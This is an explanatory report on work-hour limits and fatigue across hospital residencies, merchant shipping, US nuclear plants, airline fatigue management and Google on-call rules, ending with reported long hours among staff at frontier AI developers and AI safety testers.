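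The difference in staffing is a better explanation. In the 2004 trial, the hospital added an intern to keep the workload steady. In ROSTERS, each unit decided how to staff the new schedule, and the number of patients per resident rose by 31 percent. Shorter hours explain only part of that increase. A team of the same size working 9.5 percent fewer hours would have about 10 percent more patients per resident on duty. The units also recorded 7 percent more patient-days during the shorter schedule. Together, these two changes would raise the number of patients per resident by only about 18 percent, so some units may also have had fewer residents on the roster.

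### How a shift limit can use up slack

A resident with 6.7 patients has about nine minutes an hour for each of them, and a resident with 8.8 has less than seven. If routine care takes six minutes per patient each hour, the first resident has about 20 minutes an hour to spare, and the second has about seven.

| Patients per resident | Routine work per hour | Time to spare per hour |
|---|---|---|
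| 6.7 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 8.8 | 53 minutes | 7 minutes |

If one patient suddenly needs an extra 15 minutes, the first resident can provide it without neglecting anyone, but the second has to take eight of those minutes from other patients, perhaps by skipping a check on a drug dose. The shorter schedule gave the second resident more sleep but removed most of the slack in the shift.

Doctors call this work compression, meaning the same work in fewer hours. It puts residents under deadline pressure, and extra sleep may not make up for that. To avoid it when hours fall from 68.4 to 61.9 a week, a hospital needs about 10.5 percent more residents, or one more for every nine or ten. A small unit that needs only a third of an extra resident must either add a whole one, as the Boston hospital did, or accept the heavier load.

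Results from individual hospitals fit this explanation. Errors increased at the three units with the most patients per resident at the start and fell at the unit with the fewest. Landrigan and colleagues also cite evidence that safety may get worse when an intensive care doctor looks after more than seven patients a day. The average load was just under seven on the long schedule and well over seven on the shorter one.

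However, ROSTERS did not assign workload at random, and the statistical evidence that workload was the cause is weak. When the researchers adjusted for the exact number of patients per resident, the shorter schedule appeared to reduce errors by 46 percent. The estimated reduction was 26 percent when they divided workload into four levels, but with three levels the estimate became a 32 percent increase. Because the direction of the estimate depends on how workload is grouped, these analyses cannot establish whether workload was the cause. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French advice on staffing intensive care, reports that the difference disappeared after adjustment, which overstates the certainty of the result.

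Errors by staff other than residents also rose by about 60 percent, from 52.5 to 84.2 per 1,000 patient-days. Overloaded residents may have left more work to nurses and senior doctors, or something else may have changed in the units. The data collectors knew which schedule the residents were working, which could have influenced what they reported. At one hospital the error rate was about six times as high on the shorter schedule as on the longer one, and at another it was a quarter as high. Shift length alone is unlikely to explain such large differences between hospitals.

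ROSTERS suggests that a shift limit can fail to make patients safer even when it gives residents more sleep, most plausibly because of workload. A trial that varied shift length and staffing separately would be a much better test. The French guidelines also cite an intensive care trial by Parshuram and colleagues, which compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours and found no difference in adverse events.

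ACGME's rules set exact limits on residents' hours but not on their workload. They require "manageable patient care responsibilities" and leave each specialty to define that. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had recommended cutting residents' hours only with enough money and staff to support the change. The 2011 cap came with no firm limit on workload and no funding for more staff.

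### More handoffs

Shorter shifts also mean more handoffs, in which a doctor who knows the patient passes responsibility to one who may not. In 1994, Laura Petersen and colleagues examined whether this puts patients at risk. Among patients who had suffered a potentially preventable injury, 26 percent were under the care of a doctor from another team when it happened, compared with 12 percent of similar patients who had not been injured.

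Suppose a patient stays five days and changes doctors once a day under 24-hour shifts or twice a day under 12-hour shifts. If each handoff has a 5 percent chance of losing an important fact, the chance of at least one loss is 23 percent with five handoffs and 40 percent with ten. If a better handoff method halves the risk each time, the chance with ten handoffs falls to 22 percent, about the same as with five handoffs at the original risk.

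The best-known attempt to improve handoffs is I-PASS, a checklist with training for doctors. The doctor going off duty says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what might go wrong. The doctor taking over repeats the main points back. Amy Starmer and colleagues tested it in nine children's hospitals and published the results in 2014. Errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23 percent, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

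The researchers compared the hospitals before and after the change, with no control group, so other improvements could have contributed. But injuries that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the hospitals were not simply treating healthier patients. The improvement was statistically significant at six of the nine hospitals.

Handoffs do not explain the results of ROSTERS very well. The number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six units, but errors rose at only three. In the 2004 trial, errors fell despite extra handoffs. Landrigan's team had prepared for them by giving interns a standard form and an hour of overlap in the evening, when a senior resident supervised the exchange. More handoffs are a real drawback of shorter shifts, but hospitals can reduce it with time and training.

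### What residents report

Surveys of residents link long shifts to errors much more strongly than the randomized trials do. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* drew on 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 interns. The odds of reporting a serious error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four shifts of 24 hours or more as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more.

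This study compared people with themselves, as the Finnish study of injuries among hospital staff did. But the interns decided which errors were due to fatigue, and someone who has just worked five nights is more likely to blame a mistake on tiredness. Interns may also have had sicker patients in months with more overnight shifts.

A 2023 study by Matthew Weaver and colleagues extended this work to 4,826 residents in their second year or later. Among those who averaged no more than 80 hours a week, the odds of reporting a medical error were 84 percent higher in months with at least one shift of 24 hours or more, and the odds of reporting a preventable injury to a patient were 51 percent higher. The 2011 cap did not cover these residents, so the findings count against ACGME's assumption that experience would protect them.

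Weaver's team also found that the odds of an error more than doubled when residents worked 60 to 70 hours a week instead of 48 or fewer. Someone who works 65 hours instead of 48 has about 35 percent more time to make a mistake, so the extra time explains only part of the increase. The type of work may explain another part, because residents' shorter weeks often fall in clinics, where an error is less likely to be serious.

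Surveys taken before and after the 2011 cap gave conflicting results. Weaver's group found that interns' reports of serious errors fell by about a third. Srijan Sen and colleagues found that the share of interns worried about having made a serious error rose from 19.9 to 23.3 percent. The average working week in Sen's study fell by less than three hours, which is another reason not to expect a large effect from the cap.

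### Residents' own safety

The evidence that long shifts endanger residents themselves is stronger. In 2005, Laura Barger and colleagues used the same monthly survey of interns to study car crashes. The odds of a crash were 2.3 times as high after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a shorter one, and the odds of a near miss were 5.9 times as high. Each such shift in a month raised that month's risk of a crash on the way home by 16 percent.

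Crashes are also self-reported, but people are less likely to forget or reinterpret a crash than a small mistake at work. In a hospital, a nurse or senior doctor may notice a resident's wrong dose, but nobody is there to correct a resident who falls asleep at the wheel. This may be why long shifts have a clear effect on crashes but not on patient deaths.

Residents who drive home after long shifts may have had very little sleep. According to Public Citizen, residents in Weaver's study slept an average of about 2.5 hours during shifts of more than 24 hours, and did not sleep at all in 14 percent of them. ACGME requires hospitals to offer sleeping rooms and safe transport to residents who may be too tired to get home. These measures help only if residents recognise that they need them, and people who are short of sleep are bad at judging their own condition.

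Residents also report more injuries from needles and other sharp instruments when they work longer hours. Lark and colleagues conclude that there is reasonable agreement that working more than 80 hours a week is harmful, but that the safety of shifts over 24 hours is still disputed. They point out that most injury studies rely on residents' memory, sometimes over long periods.

Trials that measured alertness had less consistent results. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, describes one in which emergency doctors did worse on mental tests after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift. Residents in ROSTERS also had fewer lapses of attention on the shorter schedule. Other trials, including the one by Parshuram and colleagues, found no difference in fatigue. Cutting a shift from 24 hours to 16 may not reduce fatigue much for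 someone who then works several nights in a row and sleeps badly during the day.

### The case for continuity

Many doctors who train residents oppose strict shift limits for reasons other than patient deaths. A resident who admits a patient in the afternoon and stays overnight sees whether the diagnosis was right and how the treatment worked, while one who leaves at 7 p.m. may learn the outcome only from a note. Surgical residents with a fixed finishing time may also have to leave before an operation ends.

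Educators also worry about how hour limits affect professional attitudes. *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards*, a statement from teachers of emergency medicine, warns of a "clock punching" mentality and criticizes the paperwork needed to justify staying late with a sick patient. ACGME dropped the term "duty hours" because it might suggest that residents' duty to leave on time came before their duty to patients. ACGME also argues that residents who experience fatigue under supervision will manage it better when they practise alone.

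Supervised practice may teach a doctor to ask for help or take a nap, but nobody has shown that it reduces the effects of lost sleep. Public Citizen adds that fully trained doctors usually work fewer hours than residents, so residents are preparing for conditions that many of them won't face.

Lark and colleagues reviewed four studies of education and found no significant difference in exam scores between residents on longer and shorter shifts. Written exams may not measure what educators most want to protect, such as surgical skill and the ability to recognise a patient who is getting worse.

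Residents disagree about the limits, largely by specialty. In FIRST, only 13 percent of surgical residents preferred the standard limits, and residents were about equally satisfied with their education in both groups. In iCOMPARE, interns in the flexible programmes were more likely to be dissatisfied with their education. Surgeons may gain more from staying, because a long shift can let them finish an operation, while an intern on a medical ward may spend the same hours on paperwork and routine checks. A single limit for every specialty will therefore disadvantage some residents more than others. However, surgeons who prefer flexibility still face the risk of driving home tired after a 28-hour shift.

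## Why do limits on paper fail to produce rest, and what works better?

Limits on hours tend to fail when the people who exceed them also keep the records, and when nothing forces the employer to add staff. Merchant shipping has both problems. US nuclear plants, some airlines and Google use approaches that partly address these problems, but there is little direct evidence that these approaches reduce errors.

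### Rest rules at sea

Two international treaties set minimum rest for seafarers, one on training and watchkeeping and the other on working conditions. Seafarers must get at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days. They may take the daily rest in two parts if one lasts at least six hours. Since a week has 168 hours, these minimums permit up to 91 hours of work. Countries may instead cap work at 72 hours a week.

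Even a limit of 91 working hours a week can be too low for a ship where two officers alternate six-hour watches, as the mates of the Exxon Valdez roughly did. Watches take each officer 84 hours a week, which leaves an hour a day for cargo, paperwork, drills and port arrivals. One of the day's two six-hour breaks must also be uninterrupted, so an officer violates the rule if a port call cuts into one break and a drill into the other.

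*A culture of adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020) concluded that this watch system is incompatible with the rest rules in practice. It recommended that inspectors treat use of the system as enough reason for a detailed inspection.

### How often crews adjust their records

Baumler's team, at the World Maritime University in Sweden, interviewed 81 people, including seafarers, port inspectors, shipowners' representatives and accident investigators. They found that crews widely under-reported their work or altered the records afterwards to show compliance. Interviewees thought the same could happen to almost any record on board, including maintenance, drill and risk assessment records.

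The university followed this with an online survey in 2022. Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying an inconvenient truth*, analysed 6,304 valid responses from seafarers of 113 nationalities:

| Seafarers' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Exceed the limits at least once a month | 88.3% |
| Exceed them more than ten times a month | 16.5% |
| Never adjust their records | 31.6% |
| Never have a full day off during a contract | 78.3% |
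| Report breaches to their company | 50.3% |
| See an imbalance between workload and crew size | 87.6% |

The average working week was 74.9 hours, which is well within the 91 hours that the rest minimums permit.

These percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests. Seafarers chose whether to answer, and those with a grievance about their hours had more reason to. A charity set up by the international transport workers' union paid for the work, though the researchers report that it did not interfere. Some of the averages are also inconsistent. Respondents reported 11.5 hours of work and 10.8 hours of rest a day, which leaves 1.7 hours unexplained, and seven days of 11.5 hours would total about 80 hours, not the 75 reported.

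But the evidence for the practice itself is strong, because the interviews, the survey and accident investigations all point to it. A separate Cardiff University survey of over 1,200 seafarers found that more than a third had slept too little in the previous 48 hours, which was worse than in 2011 and 2016. Helen Sampson, the university's director of research on seafarers, called fatigue an "intractable problem" despite better monitoring of hours, according to gCaptain's *Study Reveals Growing Crisis of Fatigue and Healthcare Access Among Seafarers*.

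### Why crews falsify

Baumler and colleagues identified undersized crews as the root cause. Of the seafarers they interviewed, 17 (85 percent) attributed false records to having too few people, particularly during port work. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, approves its minimum crew size, but the researchers found that flag states often did not apply the agreed principles for setting it. When a crew is too small, the work takes more hours than its members may lawfully work, and they can comply only by leaving some of it undone.

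The officer who writes an honest record also suffers most of the consequences. In the survey, 80.2 percent of seafarers gave avoiding trouble at inspections as a reason for adjusting records, 75 percent wanted to avoid problems with their company, and 31.1 percent stood to gain money. Many work on short contracts and fear that they won't get another. When seafarers reported a breach, companies usually questioned or ignored the report, and they added crew in only 22.4 percent of cases.

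Inspectors rarely discover the adjustments. Baumler's team found that, for rest, port inspectors systematically checked only the watch schedule and the rest records, and seldom had time to find out whether the records were accurate. Recording software can encourage officers to change entries by flagging a breach as they type it in.

Closer inspection can catch false records. In its guidance, the Norwegian Maritime Authority tells inspectors to be suspicious if someone has logged the same hours every day through port calls, drills and bad weather. In August 2026, a week after the cargo ship Misje Verde sank a family's leisure boat off Sweden, the agency inspected the ship without warning and found breaches of the rest rules, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dagens Nyheter*. Nobody has shown that those breaches caused the collision.

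### The grounding of NCL Salten

At 5:06 a.m. on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten missed a turn in the Trondheim fjord in Norway and ran ashore at about 16 knots. It stopped seven metres from a cabin (Schuler, 2025, *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*). None of the 16 crew was hurt. The second officer, alone on watch, admitted he had fallen asleep. According to gCaptain, the ship had called at three ports in the previous 24 hours.

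The bridge had an alarm for this situation. An officer has to respond to it at a set interval, which international standards put between 3 and 12 minutes, or it sounds on the bridge and then calls other officers. The alarm was off because the captain had not switched it on when the ship left port, and he took the key with him when his watch ended at midnight.

The captain told the court that a problem with the ship's cargo and draught had distracted him at departure and while he handed over the watch, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. In August 2026 the court gave him a suspended sentence of 30 days. Levold (2026), in *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel*, reported that the court found him inattentive but not deliberately careless. The second officer denied negligence and was expecting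 a trial in the autumn.

The captain's lawyer argued that the ship was moving fast enough that it could have grounded even with the alarm on, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. At 16 knots a ship covers 3.2 nautical miles in 12 minutes, so this is possible if the officer fell asleep shortly before the turn, but less likely if he had been asleep for much longer. The prosecution said the ship had no active control for an extended period, according to Skurtveit (2026), in *Kaptein og styrmann er tiltalte etter konteinarskipet gjekk på land i Trondheim*.

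Falling asleep on watch is more direct evidence of fatigue than investigators had for the Exxon Valdez or Colgan Air. The public accounts contain much less about why he was so tired. The charges concern unsafe navigation and the alarm, and don't cover how much the officer had slept or who decided the size of the crew. NCL (2025), the company that chartered the ship, promised a full investigation of the root causes. Norway's maritime authority found that the ship's safety management system fell short of requirements and set a three-month deadline for correcting it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). But the grounding is missing from the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Current investigations*, a list from spring 2026 that includes two boating accidents from the same month as the grounding. A criminal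 case determines whether someone on board broke the law, so it may never examine the staffing decisions that can leave a watch officer tired.

Other ships also sail with their alarms off. MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's marine investigators, found a disabled alarm on another ship and made recommendations on fatigue and crew size. After the cargo ship BBC Marmara ran aground at 3:32 a.m. in 2021, British investigators described disabled alarms and false records as endemic in the industry, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK MAIB* (2023). The officer on watch was asleep then too, but had probably also been drinking.

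### Work hours at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has enforced a much stricter rule since October 2009. The rule, Subpart I of Part 26 of its regulations, covers operators, maintenance workers, security officers, fire crews, and the chemistry and radiation staff needed in an emergency. It does not cover most office engineers.

Covered workers may work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. They must normally have 10 hours off between shifts and a 34-hour break every nine days. Required days off vary with the job and shift length. Operators on 12-hour shifts must average 2.5 days off a week, which leaves an average working week of 54 hours. The NRC later let plants comply by meeting a 54-hour average instead of counting days off.

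The requirements loosen for up to about 60 days when a plant shuts a reactor for refuelling or repairs. Operators then need three days off in every 15. Twelve 12-hour shifts in 15 days come to about 67 hours a week, the point at which work began to cut into sleep in the ten-person team example. On that example's assumptions, a worker on this schedule would use up their reserve but mostly avoid a sleep debt. Even these looser limits would prohibit a month of 12-hour days like the one before the Texas City explosion.

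The current rule differs most from the 1982 policy that preceded it in how it handles waivers. The old policy had similar caps on hours but let plant managers authorise exceptions in very unusual circumstances, and some granted many, especially during outages. Now a senior shift or security manager must determine that a waiver is necessary to prevent or reduce a threat to safety or security. Finishing an outage on schedule does not qualify. A trained supervisor must also assess the worker face to face within the four hours before the extra work begins and conclude that the person can do the job safely.

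Plants must report their waivers to the NRC each year. Fewer waivers would not necessarily mean that people slept more, because a plant can avoid waivers by scheduling everyone just under the caps.

Workers may also declare themselves too tired to work safely. The plant must then stop them working, with a narrow exception while it finds someone else to fill a legally required post. It must reassess them or give them at least 10 hours off before they return. The rule also requires an assessment when a colleague or supervisor notices signs of fatigue, and after certain accidents.

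In March 2020, the NRC offered nuclear plants quick, temporary exemptions from its work-hour limits in case the pandemic left them short of staff. Plants that received one could schedule people for up to 86 hours in a week and for 14 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts, with at least six days off in 30. The refinery industry's first fatigue standard allowed the same 14-shift run during outages, but a nuclear plant had to ask its regulator, accept replacement limits and return to the normal ones when the exemption ended.

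It is still uncertain how much the rule improved safety, because it took effect at every US plant at once, leaving no comparison group, and serious nuclear accidents are too rare to compare rates before and after. The argument for the rule is based on its design, which closes several of the loopholes that crews use at sea.

### Fatigue risk management

A fixed limit is the same for every 12-hour duty, whether or not the worker could sleep beforehand. Fatigue risk management is meant to correct this with data. A planner uses a computer model of sleep pressure and the body clock to estimate alertness for each hour of a draft roster, then changes the duties with the lowest estimates. Staff report when they are tired, and some wear wrist sensors or take reaction tests so the company can compare the model's estimates with real sleep.

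The models do have some predictive value. In a 2006 study for the US railway regulator, Steven Hursh and colleagues collected the work schedules of train crews for the 30 days before 1,400 accidents. Human error caused 400 of the accidents, and the other 1,000 had causes such as faulty track. Accidents due to human error were more common when the model predicted low alertness, and about 65 percent more common at the lowest scores. The other accidents did not follow this pattern, so the result is unlikely to reflect a general danger of working at night. But a model that uses only schedules cannot account for other causes of lost sleep, such as a driver staying up with a sick child.

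Planned naps have experimental support. In a NASA study published in 1994, 12 long-haul pilots took turns resting in their seats for 40 minutes during a quiet part of the flight, and slept for about 26 minutes on average. Another nine pilots did not rest. During the last half hour before landing, recordings of brain waves and eye movements showed 22 brief episodes of drowsiness among the nine who had not rested and none among the 12 who had napped. The study was small, but it measured alertness shortly before landing, when pilots needed it, and did not rely on how alert they felt.

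Evidence for complete fatigue risk management systems is weaker. Madeline Sprajcer and colleagues reviewed 231 publications in 2022 and found few that tested a whole system. They inferred that these systems probably improve safety because several of their parts do, but that inference is reasonable only for companies that use the parts well. When a cruise vessel hit a mountainside in New Zealand's Doubtful Sound, investigators found it virtually certain that the tired master had fallen asleep at the helm. The operator had a safety system, but it did not monitor actual rest hours, according to TAIC's *Fatigue led cruise vessel impacting Doubtful Sound mountainside*.

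Critics object that fatigue risk management gives operators a way around limits. US airlines can exceed the limits in the passenger pilots' rule if the FAA accepts that their system keeps risk at least as low as the limits do. The refinery industry used similar reasoning to defend its long runs of outage shifts. In each case the company collects the data, proposes how much fatigue is acceptable and saves money if longer duties are allowed.

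A planner who relied on the basic two-process model would score ten short nights nearly the same as three, which contradicts Van Dongen's results. The model's developers can add a slower component for sleep debt, but a regulator has to know enough to ask for it.

The objection is convincing against systems that replace fixed limits, but much less so against systems that work within them. Fatigue risk management can identify a duty that is legal but dangerous, such as a long night flight under the European limits. To do this, it needs honest reports. *Fatigue and the shipping company*, guidance published by the Norwegian Maritime Authority, says companies should prohibit any action against seafarers who report that they have slept too little. UPS's sick-leave deductions would not meet that standard.

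### On-call limits in software

Software companies have set their own limits for engineers who are on call to repair online services. The best-known come from Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. Site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running, may spend at most a quarter of their time on call and must spend at least half of it on engineering projects.

The limit on time spent on call determines how many people a team needs. If two engineers are on call at any time, in week-long turns, each person in a team of eight is on call one week in four. When a team is split between two sites in distant time zones, Google recommends at least six engineers at each. Each site can then cover its own daytime, so nobody has to work through the circadian low, which a cap on weekly hours can't ensure.

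Google also limits the number of incidents per shift. It found that one incident takes about six hours to deal with, including the repair, the analysis and the written review, so it set a maximum of two per 12-hour shift. If a service keeps exceeding the limit, the reliability team can hand responsibility for it back to the developers who built it, which gives them a reason to fix the faults. A limit on hours alone could have squeezed the same work into less time, as shorter shifts did for medical residents.

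The book explains why Google chose these numbers but does not compare sleep, mistakes or outages between teams that kept to the limits and teams that did not. The incident limit is also a poor measure of lost sleep, because someone might dismiss a false alarm at 3 a.m. in ten minutes and still lose an hour of sleep. Google can change or ignore the limits, since no outside body enforces them.

### Five differences between the designs

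| | Merchant ships | US nuclear plants | Airline fatigue risk management | Google's on-call limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts the hours | the crew, often by hand | the plant, which reports to the NRC | the airline, with some sleep data | the team and its managers |
| Which work is covered | all work on board | all work by staff in listed safety jobs | all duty by flight crew | on-call time and incidents, not total hours |
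| Who may waive | the captain in an emergency, and the flag state within treaty limits | a senior manager, for safety or security only, after an assessment | the regulator approves departures from its limits | the company |
| Whether staff are added | seldom | not by formula, but required days off make thin crews hard to schedule | the airline decides | yes, through minimum team sizes |
| Whether reporting is safe | often not, because jobs are insecure | workers have a right to declare fatigue | depends on the airline | reviews of incidents avoid blame, with no outside protection |

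Accurate records of working hours are necessary but may achieve little alone, as experience with truck drivers' electronic logs suggests. Better records at sea would show the crew shortage but not fix it. Seafarers might even be worse off at first, if companies punished them for the breaches recorded.

A limit's coverage and waivers determine whether employers can move excess hours elsewhere. Google's limit on on-call time does not stop an engineer from working late on a project all week. The nuclear rule counts nearly everything its covered workers do, but a tired engineer in the plant's offices, whom it does not cover, can still make an error that others carry out. Its waivers are the best part of the design, because a manager cannot use them to catch up on a late schedule. They work only if the supervisor who assesses the worker is willing to refuse, and that supervisor usually works for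 the plant too.

No study has varied these five features separately, so any ranking is partly a judgement, but staffing probably matters most. When there is more work than the available staff can do in their lawful hours, someone has to falsify the record, rush the work or obtain an exemption. Crews, residents and Indian airlines have each done one of these. Baumler and colleagues therefore asked governments to develop binding rules on crew size, based on the work a ship does in port as well as at sea. The Coast Guard had received much the same advice 30 years earlier, after the Exxon Valdez grounding.

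## How long do people at frontier AI developers work, and do any legal limits apply?

Engineers and researchers at frontier AI developers have told reporters that they work 70 to 100 hours in busy weeks. Outsiders cannot check these figures, because no major developer appears to have published records of its staff's hours. US law sets no maximum hours for these jobs. Legal limits in Europe and East Asia would prevent many employees from working such weeks for months at a time, but several of these limits exempt researchers or people who control their own time.

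### What staff have told reporters

The most recent figures come from a BBC report of 10 August 2026, for which reporters interviewed current and former staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder*, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work a week. According to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, which summarises the same interviews, the pushes sometimes lasted several weeks, and some people worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period. It is unclear from these summaries whether anyone worked 90 hours a week for several weeks in a row, which would produce a much larger sleep debt than one such week.

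Only one person in these accounts, a former technical employee of OpenAI, gave a figure for ordinary weeks. They said they had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025. They now work 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, and more before a release. Some later coverage confuses the two jobs. For example, InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article on the technology site Gizmodo, gives 50 to 60 hours as the usual working week at OpenAI.

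In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported even longer weeks, with top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly working 80 to 100 hours (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025, *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*). This is a small group, and some of its members have become multimillionaires. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* applied the figure to whole teams, which goes further than the Journal's wording.

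According to a 2025 WIRED report cited by Firstpost, an Indian news site, OpenAI was closing for a week to let staff recover after months in which many had worked 80 hours a week, though executives would keep working.

| Hours per week | Who worked them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | top researchers and executives at the biggest labs | Wall Street Journal reporting, 2025 |
| more than 90 | some OpenAI and Anthropic staff during development pushes | BBC interviews, 2026 |
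| 90 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | his own public remarks |
| 80 | many OpenAI staff, for months | WIRED report, 2025 |
| at least 70 | one former OpenAI employee, in most weeks | BBC interview, 2026 |

Google co-founder Sergey Brin also recommended long hours in a 2025 memo, telling staff in the company's AI unit that "60 hours a week is the sweet spot of productivity", according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software work. He complained in the memo that a number of people worked less, so 60 hours was evidently not universal at Google. The newsletter also quotes a post by an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who described the team as "grinding in the office day and night". Posts like this may be meant to impress recruits and investors, and they are weak evidence of normal working hours.

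### Seven weeks on Codex

Calvin French-Owen has given the most detailed account of a single launch. He was one of the engineers who built Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes and edits software, in seven weeks in 2025. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI* lists the team as eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two go-to-market managers and a project manager.

French-Owen called the Codex project probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that most nights the team was up until 11 or midnight, that his newborn woke him at 5:30, and that he was heading back to the office at 7. He also worked most weekends. On those nights he could have spent at most 5.5 to 6.5 hours in bed, about as much as the six-hour group in Van Dongen's experiment. The Codex project lasted more than three times as long as that experiment.

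French-Owen added in his blog post that five people stayed up until 4 a.m. the night before the launch to deploy the software, and were back at the office for the 8 a.m. announcement. They were changing a large live system during the circadian low, when their day had probably begun more than 20 hours earlier.

French-Owen's account is more useful than a weekly total because it includes times of day, which allow a rough estimate of his sleep. But it describes one person's hardest weeks, and his baby determined when he woke up. The team list includes no safety staff. People elsewhere in the company may have tested Codex before its release, but his routine cannot show how long they worked.

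### Choice and pressure

Many of the people who spoke to the Journal said they worked these hours by choice. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, described the work as trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said there did not seem to be "any kind of natural stopping point", and that she spent free time exploring new ideas because she did not want to leave them untried.

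The BBC's interviewees described less freedom. The former OpenAI employee described regular crisis meetings and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Workers at Meta said they felt on call even when they were not working, and that managers moved them to AI projects with little warning, which they called being "drafted". Meta has reportedly softened this practice.

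Both descriptions can be accurate, since a famous researcher with several job offers can refuse work more easily than an engineer who fears the next review. Choosing to work long hours probably affects how people feel about them, and perhaps how soon they burn out, but there is no reason to think it reduces the sleep they need. Someone who expects a harsh review also has a reason to hide tiredness from managers, much as seafarers on short contracts have a reason to falsify their rest records.

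Some of the pressure comes from decisions that leave less spare staff capacity. When Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit in October 2025, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that each remaining person would be "more load-bearing". He argued that a smaller team needs fewer conversations to reach a decision. That may well be true, but a smaller team also has less capacity to absorb a surge in work.

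Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, described a similar loss of spare computing capacity. He told the BBC that internal engineering systems failed more often after Google moved processors and memory to AI projects, and that engineers often had to work through the night as a result. He said his sleep had improved since he left. His account is one of the few that mention sleep, but the engineers he described were not necessarily building AI models.

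### How far the figures can be trusted

Most of the published figures come from the BBC, the Journal and WIRED, which may have interviewed some of the same people. Articles that repeat the figures add no new evidence. *Burning out*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says the opening of the Journal's article captured how the previous year or two had felt. The essay supports the general picture of strain, but not any particular number of hours.

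Reporters also do not choose interviewees at random. An engineer who goes home at six gives them little to write about, and someone who left after a hard year may remember its worst weeks best. Even honest estimates tend to be too high. *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (Robinson et al., 2011) compared Americans' estimates of their working week with time diaries and found that people who claimed the longest weeks overestimated the most. A reported 90 hours could easily be 75 or 80 hours of actual work.

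The reports are still hard to dismiss because they cover several companies, some people spoke under their own names, and senior figures such as Brockman have described long hours with pride. There is good evidence that some people at frontier AI developers work about 80 hours or more in some weeks, but it doesn't reliably show how many people do so, how often, or for how long at a time. None of these sources includes measurements of sleep.

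Information about safety staff's hours is especially scarce, although these staff matter most for whether a dangerous model gets released. The clearest figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff worked 20-hour days while testing GPT-4o. A survey of engineers would not fill this gap, because testers may work on a different schedule. They may be idle until a model is ready and then have only a few days to examine it, so their average hours over a year could look moderate even if their hours before a launch were extreme.

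### Stress at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, often before their release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of mental distress. Four people familiar with the institute linked the distress to intense testing ahead of new releases and to how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. 이 (2026) summarised the story for the Korean newspaper Electronic Times in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we creating a monster?").

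This is evidence of stress, and possibly of burnout, but not directly of fatigue. A well-rested tester could still be frightened by what a model can do, and shorter hours would not remove that fear. The intense testing before releases is closer to deadline pressure. A developer normally decides when to release its model, so the institute has limited control over how much time its testers get, and they would have less if the model arrived late or launched early. It is also hard to judge how common the problem is from several cases of leave without knowing the number of staff and the usual rate of such leave.

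### Do AI tools shorten the working day?

AI developers often present their products as a way to work less. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed that employers try a 32-hour, four-day week without cutting pay, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI proposes four-day workweek to share AI productivity gains* (2026). The former OpenAI employee, who left before the proposal, told the BBC that the company had not tried a four-day week while they were there.

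The available studies suggest that people often spend the time they save on one task doing other work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and continued later into the day, and they also had to check what the tools produced. The study relied largely on observation and interviews and had no comparison group of employees without the tools, so other changes at the company could explain part of the result.

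ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring employees' computer use, analysed the activity of 9,140 office workers. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that AI users had workdays spanning up to 90 minutes longer. Activity logs do not rely on workers' memory, but the span of a workday includes breaks. Someone who logs on at 8 a.m., takes three hours off in the afternoon and finishes at 9 p.m. has a span of 13 hours but has worked at most ten. The comparison also does not show that AI lengthened workdays, because people with more work may be quicker to adopt the tools.

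A long span could still affect sleep, since a 13-hour span leaves only 11 hours before the next day's start.

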